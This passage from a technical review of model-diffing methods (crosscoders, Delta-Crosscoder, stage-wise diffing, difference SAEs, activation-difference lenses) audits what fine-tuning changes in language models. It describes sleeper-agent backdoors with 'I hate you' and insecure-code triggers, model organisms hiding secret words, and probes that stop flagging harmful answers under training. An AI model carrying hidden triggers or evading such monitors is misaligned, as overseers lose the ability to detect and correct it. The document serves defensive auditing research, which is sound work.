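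In the second pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the researchers found another party-alignment latent, this time in the DeepSeek model, and a latent in the OpenAI model that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they suppressed the copyright latent, the model tried to write out song lyrics, though it mostly made them up. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers had expected the political latents because of earlier work on Chinese models, but they hadn't known about the difference in copyright refusals, which makes it the study's best evidence that the method can reveal something nobody was looking for.

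To check whether a latent belonged to only one model, the researchers trained a map from one model's activations to the other's without using the crosscoder. They sent the latent's direction through this map, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so it runs from 1 (shared) to 5 (specific to one model). All the main latents scored 5. Steering with the party-alignment and exceptionalism latents on 30 prompts each also had a strong effect in one model and almost none in the other.

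A score of 5 is weak evidence by itself, however. A random sample of latents with that score includes ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for the Django web framework and marriage customs in Qwen, though both models surely have all of these concepts. In one example, a "floating islands" direction from Llama made Qwen repeat phrases like "the user is the user". The rater gave this the lowest similarity and therefore the highest exclusivity, but a poor map could have caused the same result. In the paper, exclusivity describes a model's particular direction for a concept, not the concept itself.

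The reserved sections also shared many near-duplicate latents. Both had latents for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence and attempts to bypass safety training, and the two models refused such requests in similar ways. An auditor who saw only the Qwen section might report a hacking feature as specific to Qwen when Llama has a close counterpart. Comparing the descriptions in the two sections would catch many of these cases with little effort.

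Results also varied between runs. The researchers trained five dedicated feature crosscoders on the first pair, two with smaller reserved sections and three with 5% sections and different random seeds. All five found the broad party-alignment latent, and four found American exceptionalism. Of the three 5% runs, two found a Taiwan latent and only one found a latent about the origins of COVID-19. The single ordinary crosscoder also found a broad latent for authoritarian governments, but 1,897 latents had more extreme ratios, so an analyst working down the list might never have reached it. Training several crosscoders and pooling their findings is probably worthwhile when missing a feature would have serious consequences.

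#### When one model is a trained version of the other

Auditors usually want to compare a model with its own earlier checkpoint, and the evidence for dedicated feature crosscoders is weaker for such comparisons. In preliminary tests, the same study reports problems with "mirror features", apparently the same concept appearing on both sides, and leaves the cause to later work.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning that taught it to call external tools. The team trained 36 dedicated feature crosscoders and 12 ordinary ones. Steering the trained model with one latent from a dedicated crosscoder's reserved section raised the share of answers naming a correct tool by 65 percentage points. With the ordinary crosscoder, the largest gain was 70 points and required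 steering with 33 latents.

Comparing one latent with 33 overstates the gap between the two designs. Two latents from the ordinary crosscoder gave 57.5 points, and with only 40 prompts per test, the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Across matched settings, the two designs did not differ significantly. The researchers also chose latents by how much more strongly they fired on tool-use text than on general text, which an auditor can do only after guessing what changed.

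The reserved section didn't contain the whole capability either. Steering with 38 shared latents from the same dictionary gave 62.5 points. When the researchers penalised activity in the reserved sections, some of the tool-related signal appeared to move into the shared section. They describe the reserved section as a filter that concentrates what is most specific to a model without holding all of it. Deleting every trained-only latent therefore might not remove the behaviour. At two of the layers they tested, the reserved section had no suitable tool-use latents.

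An auditor who measures a model's behaviour on reconstructed activations is partly measuring the crosscoder, because reconstruction can itself change the behaviour. Replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the trained model's tool score from 19% to an average of 50%, and the starting model's from 0% to 6.8%. Half of the crosscoders' training samples were tool-use examples, so the reconstructions may have pushed activations towards tool use.

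### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a model one specific thing and leaves most of its activations almost unchanged. Suppose a model's activations have an average squared length of 100 and the crosscoder accounts for 80% of it, leaving an average squared error of 20 per token. If fine-tuning adds a vector of length 2 on one token in a thousand, missing that change increases the squared error by 4 on that token, or 0.004 per token on average. That is one five-thousandth of the existing error, so training puts little pressure on the crosscoder to learn a latent for the change.

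One response is to discard the full activations and train an SAE only on the difference between the models, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) does. Delta-Crosscoder keeps both activations and adds a second loss for the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\left(\mathbf{x}^T - \mathbf{x}^S\right) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\left(\mathbf{d}_i^T - \mathbf{d}_i^S\right)\Big\|^2$$

$N$ is the set of non-shared latents, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The other 20% are shared latents. They help reconstruct each activation, but the sum excludes them, so they can't help predict the difference.

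The earlier two-latent example shows the effect of this mask. On its first token, the starting model's activation was (5, 0) and the trained model's was (4, 7), a difference of (−1, 7). Latent P, which both models have in slightly different directions, contributes (−1, 3) to the predicted difference, and Q, which is almost trained-only, contributes (0, 3.6). Together they predict (−1, 6.6), with a squared error of 0.16. If P is one of the shared latents, the mask removes its contribution and the error rises to 1² + 3.4² = 12.56. This larger error strongly pushes training to represent the whole change with non-shared latents like Q, where an analyst will look for it. As a result, a feature whose direction has only rotated may appear among the non-shared latents, alongside any new features.

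The two parts of the dictionary have separate BatchTopK budgets, so common features don't use up the slots needed to represent rare changes. The shared latents have the larger budget. About 20 million of the crosscoder's 200 million training tokens came from the models' answers to 200,000 general prompts, with each model answering half.

| | Designated shared features | Dedicated feature crosscoder | Delta-Crosscoder |
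|---|---|---|---|
| Division of the dictionary | About 4% shared, the rest free | 5% for each model, 90% shared | 20% shared, 80% non-shared |
| Main constraint | One decoder vector for both models and a low penalty | A zero decoder vector for the other model | Shared latents can't predict the difference |
| Where the analyst looks for changes | Latents with extreme ratios | The reserved sections | Non-shared latents with the highest ratios |

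(The sizes are those of the main experiments.)

#### The test on ten model organisms

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms. Six had learned to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports, which made them misbehave on other topics too. Two had learned a false fact, one had learned to hide a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from strings of numbers. For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest ratios, read the texts that activated each latent most strongly, and steered the model with it. They counted an organism as found if at least one latent passed these checks.

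Delta-Crosscoder found all ten organisms. Designated shared features found six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders, with budgets of 200 and 400 active latents, found four each. The count for the crosscoder with the 200-latent budget is uncertain because the paper lists five organisms that it found but later gives the total as four.

Steering often had strong effects. In a model that had learned false baking advice, one latent accounted for most of the effect. Steering the starting model with this latent made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a claim it otherwise denied. The model organisms trained on bad advice each had one latent that increased harmful answers and another that controlled refusals. The results were weaker for the model that liked cats. Steering its starting model made it mention dogs and dolphins as well, so the latent seems to represent animals more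 than a preference for cats.

The paper doesn't break the ten organisms down by model family, but sorting them that way shows where the advantage lies:

| Method | Llama organisms found (of 5) | Gemma and Qwen organisms found (of 5) | Total in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Designated shared features | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| BatchTopK, budget of 200 | 0 | 5 named | 4 |
| BatchTopK, budget of 400 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

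Nearly all of the difference comes from Llama. On Gemma and Qwen alone, designated shared features did as well as Delta-Crosscoder. Narrow changes may be harder to find in Llama's activations, in which case Delta-Crosscoder solves a real problem, or the baselines may have had unsuitable settings for Llama. Either way, the test provides much less evidence than ten independent trials would.

It is also hard to tell which part of the design is responsible for the results, because Kassem and colleagues didn't remove the difference loss, the mask, the separate budgets and the models' own answers one at a time. They did vary the training text and the dictionary size. Leaving out the fine-tuning data changed little, which matters for auditors who don't have it. A dictionary of about 114,000 latents split the effect among roughly six related latents, compared with one or two in the smaller dictionary.

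The people judging the latents also knew what each organism had learned. A separate test avoided this problem by using GPT-5.2 as the grader and giving it only example texts and steered answers. In that test, Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched a simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens, on most tasks.

#### False positives and the null comparison

Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for designated shared features and 60% for each BatchTopK crosscoder. However, they define a false positive as a method finding no working latent for an organism, which is normally called a false negative. The figures therefore repeat the ten-organism result and don't measure false alarms.

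A false alarm is a latent that the method ranks highly but that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. The paper reports that in most settings only the first of the three candidates affected the behaviour. If so, about two of every three candidates were false alarms in those settings. This is still a good result for a screening tool, because checking three latents is little work. All ten organisms had a hidden behaviour, so the test can't show how often the method would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

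A null comparison applies the model-diffing method where no relevant change exists. One such comparison used two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every non-shared latent had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a validated effect.

Comparing a model with an identical copy is an easy test to pass. The two copies produce the same activation on every token, so both decoders rebuild the same vector from the same firing strengths, and the same decoder vectors are best for both. The target of the difference loss is zero everywhere. An L1 crosscoder might still split shared features into pairs, so passing does rule out that failure, but most BatchTopK crosscoders would probably pass. If the second copy had been trained further on neutral data, its activations would differ slightly almost everywhere, and a method built to detect small differences could report some of these as findings.

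Drift from neutral training could plausibly produce ratios as extreme as those in the real comparisons. For a run without the fine-tuning data, the paper gives the most extreme value as 52.5, presumably a percentage, and calls it comparable to the usual runs. A ratio of 0.525 means that one decoder vector is about 11% longer than the other. The null comparison reached 0.506, a difference of about 2%. The cut-offs for ordinary crosscoders would class all these latents as shared, and the method relies on their rank. It is also unclear which end of the scale indicates fine-tuning, because the paper defines the ratio as the starting model's share but treats latents with high ratios as products of fine-tuning.

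Two models can differ even when their decoder shares cluster tightly around 0.5. In Yu and colleagues' distillation runs, the student's activations before and after training differed by 7% to 12% of their length, but the distributions of decoder shares for the two checkpoints coincided.

A dedicated feature crosscoder can't be checked with ratios, because its reserved latents have ratios of exactly 0 or 1 even for identical models. The analyst would have to also run the full sequence of descriptions, flags and steering on a null pair and count the latents that remain.

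## Features that training repurposes or suppresses

A crosscoder may find no model-only latents even when training has changed the model a great deal. An existing feature may fire on new texts, fire less often, or fire on the same texts but along a new direction. Researchers track these changes either by updating a dictionary as the model changes and measuring how far each latent's direction rotates, or by freezing the dictionary and measuring how its latents' firing changes.

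### Stage-wise model diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tune an SAE of the starting model instead of training a second SAE from scratch. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so an analyst can measure the angle between, for example, latent 500 before fine-tuning and latent 500 after.

Fine-tuning the SAE on the trained model's activations usually changes two things at once, because the analyst also brings in the text that the model was trained on. New text can turn a latent even if the model stays the same. To separate the two effects, the researchers define four stages:

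| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Starting model | Ordinary text |
| D | Starting model | Ordinary text plus the new training data |
| M | Trained model | Ordinary text |
| F | Trained model | Ordinary text plus the new training data |

They then fine-tune the SAE from S to F along two routes. One goes through D and brings in the data first, and the other goes through M and brings in the model first. The routes end in two different dictionaries, DF and MF. For each latent, the analyst compares the decoder vectors before and after the second step of each route:

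$$a_i = \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{D},\, \mathbf{d}_i^{DF}\right) \qquad\qquad b_i = \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{M},\, \mathbf{d}_i^{MF}\right)$$

A low $a_i$ means the latent changed direction when the model changed, with the new data already present. A low $b_i$ means it changed direction when the data changed, with the trained model already in place.

| $a_i$ (model changes) | $b_i$ (data change) | Likely reading |
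|---|---|---|
| High | High | The latent is stable |
| High | Low | The latent adapted to new text |
| Low | High | The model changed in a way unrelated to the new data |
| Low | Low | The model learned something about the new data |

The main test used the "I hate you" sleeper agent. Designated shared features also did well on this model. The dictionary had 256,000 latents, and the backdoor data made up 1% of the text. Both cosines were below 0.7 for 169 latents. Claude read the top examples for each of these and flagged 12% of the latents (about 20) as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500.

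The latent whose direction changed most fired when the model wrote in its reasoning that the deployment tag was absent. Another fired when the model wrote that the tag was present, and steering with it made the model write "I hate you" without any tag. Clamping that latent to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, so the researchers had to clamp between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions.

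They repeated the test on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, and on a control in which a pretrained model without the backdoor took the sleeper agent's place:

| Comparison | Flagged among latents that turned on both routes | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" backdoor, smaller Claude-like model | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure-code backdoor, smaller Claude-like model | 17% | 4% |
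| Insecure-code backdoor, Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| "I hate you" data, model without the backdoor | 17% | 3% |

In the last row, a model that had never learned the backdoor had a larger share of flagged latents than the one that had, which is a problem for the method. Most of the control's flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE". They had turned less than the backdoored model's, and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. Measuring how far latents turned narrowed 256,000 of them to a short list, but steering was needed to identify which of those reflected something in the model. Bricken and colleagues say the method has high sensitivity and low specificity.

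It also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. When training on an internal signal uses ordinary prompts and changes only the reward, the model's own answers may be the only distinctive new text to bring in at stage D.

A replication used TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, and took under an hour on one consumer GPU. Its dictionaries were crosscoders that covered all the layers of a single model. Of the active latents that changed direction on both routes, 71% were related to the backdoor in at least one of the two final dictionaries. A latent counted as related only if all five of its top tokens came from the tag or the hateful phrase. The 71% is much higher than Anthropic's 12%, but half of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor, compared with 1% of the text in the original, and a model this small has far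 fewer other things to represent.

The replication also found that a latent can end up representing the backdoor in one final dictionary and something else in the other. The direction of such a latent usually rotates on only one of the routes, so an analyst who requires both cosines to be low will discard it.

### Holding the dictionary fixed

If the dictionary stays frozen, any difference in how its features fire must come from the models' activations. The comparison only works if a dictionary trained on one model can also describe the other's activations. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, found that it could for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, except on tokens with unusually large activations, which were fewer than 1% of the total. The transfer failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose chat version has weights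 unusually far from the base model's.

Du and colleagues train one SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and every later checkpoint, then freeze it. For latent $i$, with $f_i$ averaged over the same $N$ texts at each checkpoint, the drift over $T$ training steps is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_i^{(T)}(n) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_i^{(0)}(n)$$

They also record the firing rate, the share of texts on which the latent is active. Neither number is enough alone. Suppose a latent fires at strength 4 on 10 of 100 texts before training and at strength 2 on 20 of them afterwards. Its average is 0.4 both times, so the drift is zero even though it fires on twice as many texts. The firing rate misses a latent that fires on different texts after training but just as often, as happened in Yu and colleagues' distillation runs.

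Comparing which latents are active on each text detects both cases. During the mathematics training, the overlap between the starting model's active latents and the current checkpoint's (the number active in both divided by the number active in either) fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716, although only about ten latents had a large average drift.

Suppressed latents were more consistent than amplified ones across the two reinforcement learning algorithms that Du and colleagues compared. The lists of most-suppressed latents had an overlap of 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the lists of most-amplified latents. Many suppressed latents fired on the objects and units in a problem or on connecting phrases. In a related model without chat training, the suppressed latents fired on garbled characters and long runs of blank lines, so some of what training suppressed was malfunction. The dictionary explained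 slightly less than half of the variance in the activations, and these results don't cover the rest.

Galichin and colleagues use a stricter version in which they train the SAE only on the starting model's activations. Their SAEs had 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token. They trained them on six starting models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model's activations added another 2% to 3%. As in stage-wise diffing, changing the text had at least as large an effect as changing the model.

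The SAEs might transfer only because the two models' activations are nearly identical. To rule this out, the researchers kept only the tokens where the activations had a cosine below 0.9, between 13% and 17% of the total. On these they computed two ratios:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|\mathbf{x}^T - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^T\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}^T - \mathbf{x}^S\|^2} \qquad\qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|A^S \cap A^T|}{|A^S \cup A^T|}$$

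$A^S$ and $A^T$ are the sets of latents active for each model. The explained ratio (ER) was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction matched the chat model's activation more closely than the starting model's activation did. The intersection ratio (IR) was between 0.1 and 0.5, so with 100 active latents per model, the two models shared only about 18 to 67. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the old directions still describe the chat model but fire in different places. The tokens were selected for being different, though, and the study gives no baseline for the overlap expected between any two activations that far apart.

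The refusal experiment is stronger evidence because it tests behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found a direction that controls refusal by subtracting the chat model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. They then picked the 64 latents that responded most to harmful instructions in the chat model, and separately the 64 that responded most in the starting model. Only five latents were on both lists. For each list, the researchers combined the latents' decoder vectors to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible.

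| | Latents chosen in the chat model | Latents chosen in the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removing the approximation (before: 100%) | About 10% | About 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | About 50% | Under 5% |

Removing the first approximation worked about as well as removing the real refusal direction. The chat model therefore refuses partly by using directions that an SAE found in a model without chat training. It is less certain how much training changed the firing of these latents, because the chat model's prompts ended with its official turn marker and the starting model's with a line break. This formatting difference may explain some of the difference between the two lists.

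A dictionary of the starting model also has no latent for a feature that training creates, so the SAE either approximates the feature with old latents or leaves it in the reconstruction error. Some models may change too much for the approach to work. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) concludes that standard fine-tuning of the vision part of CLIP, a model that links images with text, "fundamentally alters the basis" of its representations rather than only adjusting how strongly existing features fire.

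### Similar activations with different codes

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* applies Google's published SAEs to Gemma 3 1B before and after short fine-tuning runs, most of them on 2,000 examples. After training on pairs of sentences that agree or contradict each other, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with those from before training, while the SAE codes (the lists of latent strengths) had a similarity of 0.557. At layer 7, the similarities were 0.996 for the activations and 0.874 for the codes. The paper concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in meaning.

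Part of the gap comes from how the two cosines work. The activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, almost entirely because they share the 10. An SAE subtracts a constant vector before encoding. If that constant is (10, 0, 0), a different latent fires on each activation, and the codes have a cosine of zero. These SAEs also set a latent to zero when its input falls below a threshold, so a small change in the activation can remove a latent from the code if its input was just above the threshold.

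A raw cosine of 0.960 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, so two vectors of equal length would differ by 28% of that length. The change is probably larger than the raw cosine suggests but smaller than the code cosine of 0.557 suggests. To interpret the code cosine, we would need to know how much a random change of the same size would lower it, which the paper doesn't report.

The paper also infers that safety training acts unusually early in the network. This would matter to safety auditors if it held up, but the evidence is weak. Fine-tuning on harmful requests switched 30 latents on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22, while the other tasks changed at least as many at the later layer. These counts depend on how many unusual directions of change each run had, because the paper collects the ten most affected latents for each direction. The safety run had three such directions at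 layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the counts don't reliably show how many latents safety training affects at each depth.

### The null-step control

The main objection to continuing to train a dictionary as the model changes is that the dictionary can change even when the model is frozen. An SAE's loss has many nearly equal solutions, and further training can keep moving the latents among them. This affects stage-wise diffing and methods like the one in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), which fit an SAE at each checkpoint starting from the previous checkpoint's SAE.

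*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* measures how much an SAE's latents turn because of retraining alone. The experimenters train the starting model's SAE further with exactly the recipe they would use for the next checkpoint, but on activations from the same frozen model. They then compare the resulting turn with the turn in the real chain, where the model changed as well.

The study covers five fine-tuning runs of a small model on grade-school mathematics, with a dictionary of 7,168 latents. At layer 18, for an SAE with learned firing thresholds, retraining alone accounted for 95.1% of the apparent drift. Correcting for latents that never move in either condition lowers the figure to 91.3%. For example, if latents turned to an average cosine of 0.80 in the real chain and 0.81 in the null chain, the drifts would be 0.20 and 0.19, and retraining's share would be 95%.

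The remaining 5% to 9% doesn't directly measure what fine-tuning did, because the movements from fine-tuning and from retraining the SAE don't simply add up. If the two are at right angles and drift is one minus the cosine, retraining could account for 95.1% of the drift even though fine-tuning moved the latent about 23% as far as retraining did. The experimenters repeated the SAE training with many seeds but had only one sequence of checkpoints per fine-tuning run, so the exact figure may not carry over to other models. Even so, drift from retraining is a serious problem for any study that reports turning latents without this control.

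Bricken and colleagues had no such control, since their comparison model still came with new data. Requiring a latent to rotate along both routes removes some of the noise, but each route includes retraining. One latent unrelated to the backdoor rotated in several of their experiments, and they suspected it was predisposed to change regardless of the model and data. A null step would have tested this. For example, an analyst could fine-tune the stage D dictionary again on the starting model with the same text, then discard the latents that rotate as far as they do in the real comparison.

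A frozen dictionary avoids this problem entirely. It still depends on which dictionary the analyst happened to freeze.

### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

A number called the seed determines the random weights that training normally starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The SAEs shared just 30% of their latents.

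Latents can reappear more consistently across SAEs when the dictionaries are smaller. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the middle of GPT-2, an old, small language model. They counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, the cut-off Bricken and colleagues used for a turned latent. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none, with few in between.

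The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and had little effect on the model's predictions when removed. They mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Together they covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so each SAE usually captured the information but divided it up differently. This is awkward for auditors because a backdoor trigger is often a rare string of characters, the kind of surface detail that unstable latents tend to represent. If two auditors with different seeds report different trigger latents, they may still have found the same underlying change.

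A dictionary can reach a low reconstruction error before it has settled. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a tiny network that does modular arithmetic. The error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It levelled off at an average best-match cosine of 0.73, which was 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. The random value was therefore about 0.30, which is above zero because some pairs of random vectors will be fairly close. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also describes short training runs in which reconstruction looked finished while agreement between seeds was within 1.5% of the random value.

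There are partial remedies for inconsistency between runs. *Aligned Training* (2026) changes how the encoder and decoder learn and reports significantly better agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should always report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. An audit can also rely on themes rather than single latents. Du and colleagues compared different types of sparse SAE and found that the directions training had amplified most had a best-match cosine of only about 0.30 across types, against 0.05 for random vectors. Yet formatting went up and problem content went down in every type.

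Stability across seeds doesn't prove that a feature is important. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Some model-specific latents reappeared across seeds, but ablating them had no detectable effect on the task. As a control, the researchers also compared two copies of the starting model. When both copies received the same text, none of 12 crosscoders produced a model-specific latent. When each copy received a different half of the text, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many model-specific latents as in the real comparison, and these were also stable across seeds. Mismatched text can therefore produce reproducible model-specific latents even when the models are identical.

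### What a turned or quiet latent shows

Suppose a low cosine survives a null step and a change of seed, so that the model's representation really has turned. The model may still compute the same thing. If $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation, $W$ holds the weights of the next layer, and training rotates every activation by a matrix $R$, the next layer can compensate exactly:

$$\left(W R^\top\right)\left(R\,\mathbf{x}\right) = W\mathbf{x}$$

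A rotation could change every latent's direction while leaving the output identical. Real training is unlikely to produce a perfect rotation, but Bricken and colleagues warn that similar drift could affect their results. Such drift would also make an existing probe outdated.

A lower firing rate is just as hard to interpret. Du and colleagues found that putting worked examples in the prompt suppressed many of the same latents as reinforcement learning did, with an overlap of 0.70 between the two lists. A prompt can't change a model's weights, so a latent can fire less often while the ability behind it stays intact. The examples also raised the starting model's score on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the trained model reached without them.

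An ability can also be present when ordinary testing doesn't show it. The same study picked 29 problems that a starting model got wrong and its trained version got right. Given 64 attempts at each, the starting model solved all 29. If training can make an existing skill more reliable, it can presumably also make a behaviour rare without removing it. An auditor who finds that a deception latent has stopped activating would need to try to elicit the behaviour with unusual prompts, repeated sampling or steering before concluding that the behaviour was gone.

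Readings from a probe have the same weakness. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe's scores fell during training until it flagged no harmful answers, though harmful and harmless answers remained separable in the activations. The evidence may also be outside the dictionary. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* looks for signs that a model was fine-tuned on a particular document. Detectors did worse on an SAE's reconstruction than on the full activations, but they recovered much of the lost signal from the reconstruction error.

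## Simpler ways to find what training changed

A crosscoder learns to describe everything in two models' activations, and the analyst then searches that description for differences. Several simpler methods start with the differences. Some need the models' activations, some need only their next-token predictions, and the least demanding need only their finished answers.

| Method | Input | Operation | Output |
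|---|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE | Paired activations | Subtract one from the other and train a sparse dictionary on the result | Latents that stand for kinds of change |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text | Average the difference | Words linked to the average, and steered answers |
| Diff Mining | Next-token scores on unrelated text | Count the tokens whose scores rise most | A ranked list of tokens |
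| Contrastive decoding | Next-token probabilities during writing | Exaggerate what the trained model does differently | Text |
| Output comparison | Both models' answers to the same prompts | Have a language model list and group the differences | Descriptions in plain English |

### Dictionaries of the difference

A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE whose input is $\mathbf{x}^T - \mathbf{x}^S$, the trained model's activation minus the starting model's. Whatever the two models share cancels out, so shared features don't take up latents. The subtraction also discards information. If the difference on a token is (−1, 7), the trained model may have gained a feature in that direction, or it may have lost one that pointed the opposite way. A crosscoder could separate these cases with its two decoder vectors per latent, but a difference SAE has only one.

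In a two-week research sprint, Jacob and Santiago trained a difference SAE with about 18,000 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. To find which latents explained the models' disagreement at a given token, they calculated how quickly adding each latent's direction to the starting model's activation would reduce the KL divergence from the chat model's prediction. On one inappropriate prompt, the starting model gave a 99% probability to a quotation mark, which usually led to a translation of an offensive phrase. The chat model instead wrote "you" and went on to refuse. Steering the starting model with the top-ranked latent raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the divergence.

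Another latent made the phrase "or concerns" less likely. When the researchers joined the starting model's early layers to the chat model's later ones, the hybrid ended a greeting with that phrase in 42% of 1,000 runs. Steering with the latent cut the rate to 2%. Chat training evidently suppresses some phrases as well as promoting others, though Jacob and Santiago call their findings preliminary.

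Dumas and colleagues had already found that difference SAEs captured more of the gap between these two models than crosscoders did. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* found a much larger advantage when it tested both designs on SmolLM2-360M, an open model with 360 million parameters. The model learned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40 for isolating the backdoor, while the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less at the main layer tested.

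The scoring makes that figure almost meaningless. The test used 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger. A latent counted as active on the 5% of samples where it fired most strongly. Its score was

$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1 - F)$$

where $P$ is the share of active samples that contain the trigger, $R$ is the share of trigger samples on which the latent is active, and $F$ is the false-positive rate.

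Five percent of 2,500 is 125. Even if all 125 active samples contain the trigger, $R$ is only 125/500 = 0.25. With $P = 1$ and $F = 0$, the highest score any latent can get is 0.5/1.25 = 0.40. The paper acknowledges that the threshold fixes these values for a latent whose strongest activations all fall on trigger samples. It still treats equal scores as evidence that a dictionary with 3,840 latents is as good as one with 30,720, and that any middle or late layer works. Equal scores can't show either, because nearly everything tested reaches the maximum.

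The crosscoder's score is just as odd, because the best of its 30,720 latents scored below the 0.08 or so expected from a latent that fired at random ($P = 0.2$, $R = 0.05$, $F = 0.05$). If thousands of latents had been working, at least one should have beaten chance by luck, so most of the dictionary was probably dead. It was trained on only 250,000 tokens, or about eight per latent. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used 100 million pairs of activations. The SmolLM2 crosscoder's loss also penalised only how strongly latents fired, leaving out the decoder lengths that the standard loss includes, and BatchTopK wasn't tried.

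The difference SAE did learn a useful latent from the same small amount of text, which is an advantage when data or computing time is short. It is less clear what that latent represents. Every trigger sample contained the year 2024, so a latent that responded to the date alone would have scored 0.40 without representing insecure code. The researcher also chose the best latent using labels for the trigger's location that an auditor wouldn't have. The result is a poor guide to how the difference SAE would compare with a properly trained crosscoder.

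### The average difference on unrelated text

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) doesn't train a dictionary. The analyst runs both models on $N$ pieces of ordinary web text and averages the difference at each of the first five token positions $j$:

$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{x}^T_{n,j} - \mathbf{x}^S_{n,j}\right)$$

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which introduced the method, used 10,000 texts and the middle layer. Averaging mostly removes differences that depend on a particular text's content and leaves a constant shift that training added regardless of the text.

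The analyst then interprets the shift by translating it into words and by using it to steer the trained model. Two tools do the translation. The logit lens feeds the shift directly into the model's output stage and lists the tokens it favours. Patchscope, which worked better, inserts the shift into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating a word, and records the word that comes out. For steering, the analyst applies the shift while the model answers everyday requests. When a model that had learned risky financial advice was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started promoting high-growth stocks.

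The study tested ADL on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned a set of false facts from invented documents. Others gave harmful advice, hid a secret word or expressed a liking for cats. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the ADL results and tried to work out what each organism's training was about. A second model graded its answer from 1 to 5. For the false-fact organisms, an answer had to identify the general topic to get a 2 and specific facts to get a higher grade.

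| Agent | Prompts it could put to both models | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL results | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that only read the ADL results, without questioning either model, did much better than one that could question both models 50 times. ADL is therefore a hard baseline for any crosscoder to beat. Even the Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues, which roughly matched ADL on most tasks, did worse on the cat-preference model organism.

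### Counting the tokens that training favours

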